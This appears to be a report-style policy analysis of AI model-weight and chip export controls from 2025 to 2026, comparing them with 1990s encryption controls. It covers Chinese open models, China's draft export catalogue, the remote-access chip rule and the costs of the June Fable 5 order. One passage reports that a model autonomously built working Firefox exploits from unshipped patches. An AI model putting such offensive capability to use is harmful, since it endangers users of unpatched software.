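Before it published K3.1 Pro, Moonshot also measured how well the model could write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software weakness) and deliberately reduced that ability, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Nobody could check this until the weights came out. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, so some of the lost ability may be recoverable.

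### Use outside China

Good figures on foreign use are scarce because people who download a model don't have to report how they use it. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume that OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. The two volumes are from different months, and Fireworks has American customers and also runs non-Chinese models. The figure therefore shows that businesses use open models on a very large scale, but not how many foreign customers have switched from American products to Chinese ones.

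Price is one reason to switch to Chinese models. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, describes developers around the world turning to Chinese models because they are cheaper. The surveys of the 1990s had no good figures on users either, but Raschka and Barry at least measured how good the foreign products were.

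### The foreign availability test applied to weights

No company can currently bring a foreign availability claim for model weights, because BIS removed the licence requirement in November 2026. If the requirement returned, an American developer seeking a licence to give a Brazilian bank a copy of its best closed model would have to show that the bank could obtain a comparable model, in sufficient quantity, from a source outside American jurisdiction.

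The source would be easy to establish. Moonshot is a Chinese company, and the weights of K3.1 Pro are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Hugging Face is American, but published weights mostly fall outside the EAR, and anyone who downloads them can host them in another country.

Quantity is almost as simple as it was for cipher programs, but running the model is harder. Wen Zhou puts the file at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Just holding the compressed version would take 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size in data centres. A bank can rent that many, but a hobbyist or a company in a country with few advanced chips may not be able to. This hardware requirement does not defeat the claim, because the bank would need similar equipment for the American model.

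The main dispute would be over quality, and the outcome would depend on why the government had imposed the control. If officials were worried about general economic or military usefulness, the developer could point to a lag of about three months and to programming tests on which K3.1 Pro scores within one percentage point of Opus 5.5. If officials were worried about hacking, they could answer that the best open model was more than half a year behind and that Moonshot had deliberately weakened its own model.

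The procedure is also slow compared with the technology. K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the first closed model of comparable capability, which is about half the time the Secretary of Commerce has to decide a claim. A developer could therefore file a claim before a comparable foreign model existed and win because one came out during the review, but by then its customer would probably want a newer model.

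Even if the claim of foreign availability succeeded, a control on weights would still deny foreigners something. The Brazilian bank can already use the best American models over the internet and run a slightly older Chinese model on its own machines. A control would deny it its own copy of the best American models, which is a fairly small loss for most customers. A rival developer would lose more. With the weights of a leading closed model, a Chinese laboratory could skip months of catching up and study how the model works. Showing that ordinary customers have foreign alternatives would not address the concern about rival developers.

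### What a lag of months is worth

A foreign cipher program bought in 1995 only had to be strong enough to resist attack. A better American cipher did not make it weaker, and a sound cipher with a 128-bit key is still far beyond the reach of any key search. A good enough foreign product could therefore defeat the American export control for decades.

People often want an AI model because it is better than what their competitors have. A software company with a three-month-old model may lose business to one with the newest, and a government planning cyberattacks faces defenders who use newer models to find and repair weaknesses first. For these uses, an open model loses value whenever a better closed one appears, so a control that preserves a three-month lead is useful. But officials would have to apply the control again to each new model, and it would never delay competitors by more than the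 length of the lead.

Other uses require a fixed level of ability, so a model can be good enough for them while still behind the leading models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, which was six or seven months behind, built working exploits for six versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards to the weaknesses from repairs that Firefox's developers had written but users had not yet received. A better model would not have helped defenders stop this, because they had already found the weaknesses and were only slow to deliver the repairs.

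Fable 5, the model at the centre of the June order, illustrates both points. Less than five months after it came out on 9 June, anyone abroad could download K3.1 Pro, a foreign model that scores higher on Raschka's index and so was better overall than the one Lutnick had barred all foreigners from using. Even if Commerce had kept the order in force, it would have withheld Fable 5's general abilities only until the beginning of November, though the model's hacking skill might have stayed out of foreign hands for longer. A lead of several months would have been more than enough to cover the few weeks the government thought it might need to strengthen its defences, but not enough for a policy that depended on foreigners never having such a model.

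### Chips and distillation

Chinese AI developers are less independent than foreign cipher programmers were in the 1990s, because they need large numbers of advanced chips and may also learn from American models.

Bogaart and colleagues report that, by Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, so the 10 percent figure understates the capacity they have been able to use. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to prevent this. American officials could not have limited foreign encryption in the 1990s by restricting hardware, since refusing to sell computers to Germany would have been absurd.

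Still, Chinese developers have come within about three months of the best American models with perhaps a seventh of the computing capacity. This may be because chip limits constrain them less than supporters of the limits hope. It may also be because following takes fewer resources than leading, since a follower knows which approaches have worked and can train its models on the outputs of the leader's models.

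Distillation is the most direct way of doing this, and the follower needs only the closed model's answers, not its weights. Encryption products offered no comparable shortcut, because an observer learns nothing useful from the output of a good cipher. Rival programmers did not need a shortcut anyway, since the best methods were public.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in accusing Chinese laboratories of distillation, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a model's ability comes from copied answers. Moonshot attributes the improvement in K3.1 Pro to much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. A company can do that without copying another model's answers, although the model it started from may have learned from other models.

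The present figures are consistent with distillation contributing either a lot or a little to the progress of foreign open models. If it contributes a lot, these models will tend to stay behind the closed ones, because nobody can query a model before its developer offers it to users. The lag would then depend partly on how soon American companies release their best models and how well they police user accounts. If distillation contributes little, Chinese developers could in principle overtake the closed models.

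### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of technologies that China bans or restricts from export. Twenty-three concern AI, and the others are in medicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment.

Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out the technical limits. The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

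- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The training threshold China proposed, 10^26 operations, is the one BIS adopted in January 2025 and deleted on 19 November 2026, about five weeks after China's proposal. The parameter limit covers some models that the training threshold probably misses. For example, K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses about 104 billion of them for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek used for V3.

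The capability needed to meet the ranking condition will rise as the technology improves, without any action by officials, but they will have to decide which ranking to use. K3.1 Pro would meet the condition on the index that Willison cites but not on Agent Arena. The draft covers it either way because of its size, but whether a smaller model is covered could depend entirely on the ranking chosen. Rong's example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which he places in the top ten although its 1.6 trillion parameters put it below the size limit.

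Some of the proposed rules apply regardless of size. The draft would ban the export of models used to provide a service after being trained on what China classes as "core data", and restrict the export of those trained on what it classes as "important data". It would also ban the export of AI techniques for generating malicious code and restrict the export of those for finding software weaknesses. A strong general model can do both, so the effect of these entries will depend largely on how officials apply them.

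The ministry explained the exemptions in an interview, CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). They leave most of the present business of Chinese developers alone:

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells its use through an API, website or app | No control |
| Puts a light version on customers' own devices | No control |
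| Shares technology that is already public | No control |
| Publishes the model openly for the first time | Automatic licence, more or less on filing |
| Runs it on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary export licence |

China's basic approach resembles that of the American rule of January 2025, which also controlled copies of model weights but not online access. Its treatment of open publication is closer to the American encryption rule of 2000, although that rule required only a notice, while a Chinese developer would need a licence for a restricted model. The ministry has promised to grant this licence almost at once and to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

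Rong connects the draft with Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The registration duty that began with the announcement covers such moves. Until a final catalogue takes effect, an exporter must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The exporter decides whether its technology is listed. It must also register exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

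According to Yuyuan Tantian's (玉渊谭天) *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, soon registered and went on to release models openly and license them overseas. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, had an interest in calming foreign customers. But its report fits Moonshot's conduct. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on the promised date, in the middle of the comment period, although the model was well over the size limit. By early December the ministries were not known to have issued a final catalogue, so the registration duty was still in force.

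### Whether the encryption failure is repeating

People who think the encryption story is repeating can cite how quickly open models match closed ones. Yuyuan Tantian argues that American policy assumes AI is safe only if a few hold it, and that open-source development is undermining this assumption. The argument serves Chinese interests, but the measurements partly support it. Several times since January 2025, a foreign developer has published weights that perform about as well as closed American models from two to four months earlier, and nobody can withdraw those weights. Some open models are also American. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on Raschka's index within six months, and American law allowed Amazon to release Ergo worldwide.

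A series of critical vulnerability disclosures in October made some people who had been relaxed about open models less so. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the disclosures as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Open models were not necessarily responsible, since closed ones are better at finding weaknesses. If open models did contribute, the case for controlling dangerous models would be stronger, but it would also be clear that a control on closed American weights comes too late for the models that are already public.

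The cost of training AI models weakens the comparison with encryption. Even Yuyuan Tantian accepts that this cost gives leading developers an advantage. Foreign encryption products came from 35 countries by 1999, whereas the best foreign open models in the 2026 comparisons came from a handful of companies, all in China. The Chinese government can therefore stop most of the new supply of these models, which no single government could have done with foreign encryption in the 1990s.

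China has not chosen to do so. Its draft would let open releases go ahead almost automatically, and its developers have commercial reasons to continue them. But officials could later refuse licences that they now grant on filing, and they would know from the registration records which companies to watch. A supplier can also hold back some of a model's abilities without a government order, as Moonshot did when it weakened the hacking skills of K3.1 Pro.

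The comparison with encryption holds better for models that are already public than for future ones. American controls cannot take K3.1 Pro away from anyone who has it, just as they could not retrieve PGP from Norway. But a foreign encryption program from the 1990s could keep protecting messages after its author stopped work, while the value of an open model depends much more on the next release. If Beijing or Moonshot ended open publication tomorrow, a foreign company could still run K3.1 Pro in December 2028, but the model would be more than two years old and the company's competitors would have the newest closed models.

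## Costs to AI developers and researchers, and work moved abroad, 2025 to 2026

A foreign company may choose a Chinese open model because it is cheaper, or because it fears that the US government will cut off access to an American one. Only choices made for the second reason count as a cost of export controls, and nobody has measured how common they are. The best evidence on cost comes from the 18 days in June 2026 when Anthropic's customers lost access to two models. Most cost figures for the January 2025 weights rule are forecasts, because BIS never enforced it.

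### Preparing for the 2025 rule

Companies probably spent some money preparing for the weights rule. On 30 January 2025, the law firm Gibson Dunn advised them in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* to start immediately on assessing how the rule would affect their plans for training and deploying models, and on setting up procedures for getting licences or qualifying for exceptions. A company that followed this advice would have been preparing for almost 15 weeks when BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

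If the rule had applied, developers' main cost would have been meeting its storage conditions at foreign data centres. This cost depends on the number of sites rather than on sales, so small developers would have found it harder to bear than large ones. Lost sales would probably have been small at first, because hardly any developer sold copies of its closed weights.

Warnings in 2025 about lost business mostly concerned chips. No industry group is known to have published an estimate of lost business from controls on model weights comparable to the 1990s estimates for encryption.

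### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's business customers had urgent work to do when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every internal tool, sales platform and automated agent that might call either model, including through an alias or fallback setting. They then had to disable or redirect those calls and record when access ended. Before switching to another model, companies also had to check that using it would comply with their data-handling rules and their promises to customers. American companies had to do much of this work too.

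Some customers used the models to find flaws in their own code. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, who pointed out that taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers. The partners who used Mythos 5 to protect computer systems lost access to it for at least two weeks.

The damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's older models also stayed online, and customers who went back to them still paid Anthropic, though less. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of the Opus models.

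Anthropic's revenue gives a rough upper limit on its losses. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue was thus about $11.6 billion, or $2.3 billion for an average 18 days. Revenue over 18 days in late June was probably somewhat higher, because the company was growing quickly. But the order affected only two models. If Fable 5 would have earned a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and no customer had gone back to an older model, the loss would have been around $500 million. The actual loss was probably much lower.

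Growth slowed in the third quarter, after the order had ended. Mowshowitz blames unpopular Opus releases, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra model, problems with how Fable retained customers' data, and possibly the season. He does not mention the order. The order may have had a small lasting effect through Fable 5's stricter new classifier, which could discourage some programmers from using the model.

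There are no good figures on how many customers changed supplier. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might gradually move to home-grown models, but that only China had any to offer and Europe had no real alternative. Switching to OpenAI also carried some risk for foreign customers. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI kept the limited first release of a new model inside the United States.

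Linthicum also predicted a "chilling effect" on research, because a developer might hesitate to release a model if the government could stop its sale overnight. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models by October, so any such effect was mild or short.

### The disclosures to investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it received the order. On 26 October it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which an American company describes its business and risks before its first public share sale. Press accounts of the filing give no figure for revenue lost to the order.

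*Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus published in Business Standard, shows that Anthropic's warning of "material revenue losses" referred to the government's actions in February. That month, the President told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department declared it a security risk. The report mentions the June order as an example of something that could happen again.

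Accounts differ on what a second warning, of "significant reputational harm", refers to. Business Standard applies it to government measures of this kind generally. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, links it to the Pentagon dispute, along with the risk that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contract protections. Neither warning is therefore a measured cost of the export order.

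*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said future restrictions could last longer or cover more models, and disclosed that its export compliance had not always been effective. Anthropic had voluntarily reported some violations to the authorities, and outsiders had got around its controls. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, so these passages are better evidence of what Anthropic considers possible than of what the order cost.

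The forecasting company FutureSearch tried to isolate the order's financial effect by comparing its own predictions from before and after. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) gives these figures:

| Forecast | Before the order | During it (18 June) | After it ended (1 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion | Not repeated |
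| Market value 90 days after listing, central estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
| Latest likely date for the share sale | May 2027 | April 2028 | During 2027 |

FutureSearch attributed the rise in the central estimate to the high price of SpaceX's shares, which had just gone on sale. It thought the order mainly made bad outcomes more likely, because investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product. These are one forecaster's judgements, not observed losses. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast, so the order apparently caused no long delay.

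### Foreign staff and outside researchers

The order also shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) reported that night. Many could probably resume most of their work two weeks later, when Lutnick's second letter let them use Mythos 5 again. The number of people the order affected and the projects it delayed are not public.

A longer order of this kind would be a serious problem for a laboratory with many foreign researchers. It would have to keep them away from its newest model or apply for licences, and the agencies can take 90 days to decide an application. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 by October, so a researcher who waited three months for permission might find that colleagues had moved on to the next model.

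The 2025 weights rule exempted permanent employees, so only interns and visiting academics might have needed licences to work with the weights. Few universities would have needed such licences for their own models, because hardly any can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

Academics who only use closed models over the internet lost access to Fable 5 in June, wherever they lived. OpenAI's release later that month is a clearer case of unequal treatment, since it excluded foreigners. But only a small group of partners could use the model, so most American academics had no access either.

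Losing a hosted model can be worse for a researcher than for a business, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available. A laboratory that has downloaded an open model can keep using the same version for years. The June order gave researchers another reason to prefer open models, though there is no count of how many switched. But open models are a poor substitute for some work. For example, researchers who study the hacking abilities of the newest closed models cannot learn much about them from an open model that is six months behind.

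Foreign politicians responded quickly. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) describes European and Canadian leaders' alarm that American regulations could cut off their countries' projects. Within days of the order, some people in India called for greater use of open-source models and others proposed spending $5 billion a year on domestic AI, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). Even if India adopted the spending proposal, $5 billion a year would be small compared with a leading developer's budget. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

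### Chinese developers in foreign data centres

In the 1990s a few American companies avoided export controls by having encryption written abroad. The closest recent equivalent is Chinese developers training models on chips rented abroad. American rules already required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for its data centres in other countries. But a Chinese developer could rent the same chips from a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and its engineers could train a model over the internet from China.

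The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this by requiring a licence for chips that the supplier knows will provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the same test to customers from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo, and to any customer whose ultimate parent company is based in one of these places. Officials decide applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that recommend products to shoppers or posts to social media users.

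According to Morrison Foerster, computing is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its rated speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For 16-bit arithmetic, the limit works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second,

which is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In practice a training run might achieve 40 percent of that speed. A developer just under the limit would then need over ten years to reach 10^26 operations, but only about four months to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The limit therefore rules out the largest training runs while leaving room for smaller ones. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the limit by spreading a job across several linked sites.

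Operators are also responsible for later changes. A Malaysian data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it can rent most of them to a Chinese developer. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

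The rule also imposes new costs on companies outside China. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to Chinese customers from the rest. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier files reports. All these costs come from controlling chips, so they are weak evidence of the cost of controlling weights.

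Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, estimates how far such measures could hold China back. It compares the computing capacity installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad:

| American policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
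|---|---|---|---|
| Lets Chinese companies rent through large American cloud providers | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strictly enforces controls on rental and smuggling, and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 chip | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The stricter policy combines several measures, so the estimate does not isolate the effect of the remote-access rule. The policy's success also depends on enforcement. On 23 November Commerce added seven Southeast Asian companies to a list of foreign companies that face special licence requirements. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying computing to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce had held back Megaspeed's listing for months. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two.

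### Manus and the headquarters test

Chinese developers who rented chips abroad moved their computing out of the country but stayed in China themselves. Manus went further and moved to Singapore. Beijing later blocked its sale to Meta.

The November rule depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so a company that really leaves China may escape the limit on rented computing. It would still have difficulty buying its own chips for Singapore, where most buyers now need a licence. Beijing's new registration duty also makes leaving harder.

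Manus's relocation is the best documented of the period, but it is a poor parallel for what American companies did in the 1990s, because no American control on weights or access caused it.

### Why no American developer is known to have moved

There is no documented case of an American AI developer or researcher moving abroad because of controls on weights or access. The weights rule gave American developers little reason to leave, because they could have kept copies in most countries even if BIS had enforced it. The June order ended too soon for anyone to set up a foreign laboratory. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence about what a strict, permanent control would do.

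Moving work abroad would also be much harder than in the 1990s. To sell its email encryption program in Britain, Trusted Information Systems needed only a few British scientists and a public specification. An AI developer that could not export its weights would have to train the model again abroad. A training run of 10^26 operations would take a month on roughly 100,000 H100 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed.

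Those chips give the US government influence over foreign sites, because BIS kept its worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips when it dropped the one for weights. The June order would also have been hard to avoid by moving work abroad, because it applied to foreign users wherever they were, and sending the two models out of the country would have needed a licence.

In some ways, though, moving has become easier. With the weights requirement gone, an American developer can generally copy its models to a foreign data centre without a licence. The exemption for American companies also lets it send chips to Singapore or Brazil more easily than a local competitor can. A developer that already had its models and much of its computing abroad could transfer engineers there fairly quickly. But if it also moved its headquarters, it would lose the exemption in those five countries.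 Chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which want to host very large data centres, also need a licence. Britain and Japan face no such general requirement, so a developer could move there with fewer restrictions on its hardware.

Individual researchers can move more easily than companies. A French engineer in San Francisco could not have regained access to Fable 5 by returning to France, because the order applied by nationality. But she could have joined a French developer and worked on its models without an American licence. If a nationality rule stayed in force for years, American laboratories might lose people this way even if their data centres did not move.
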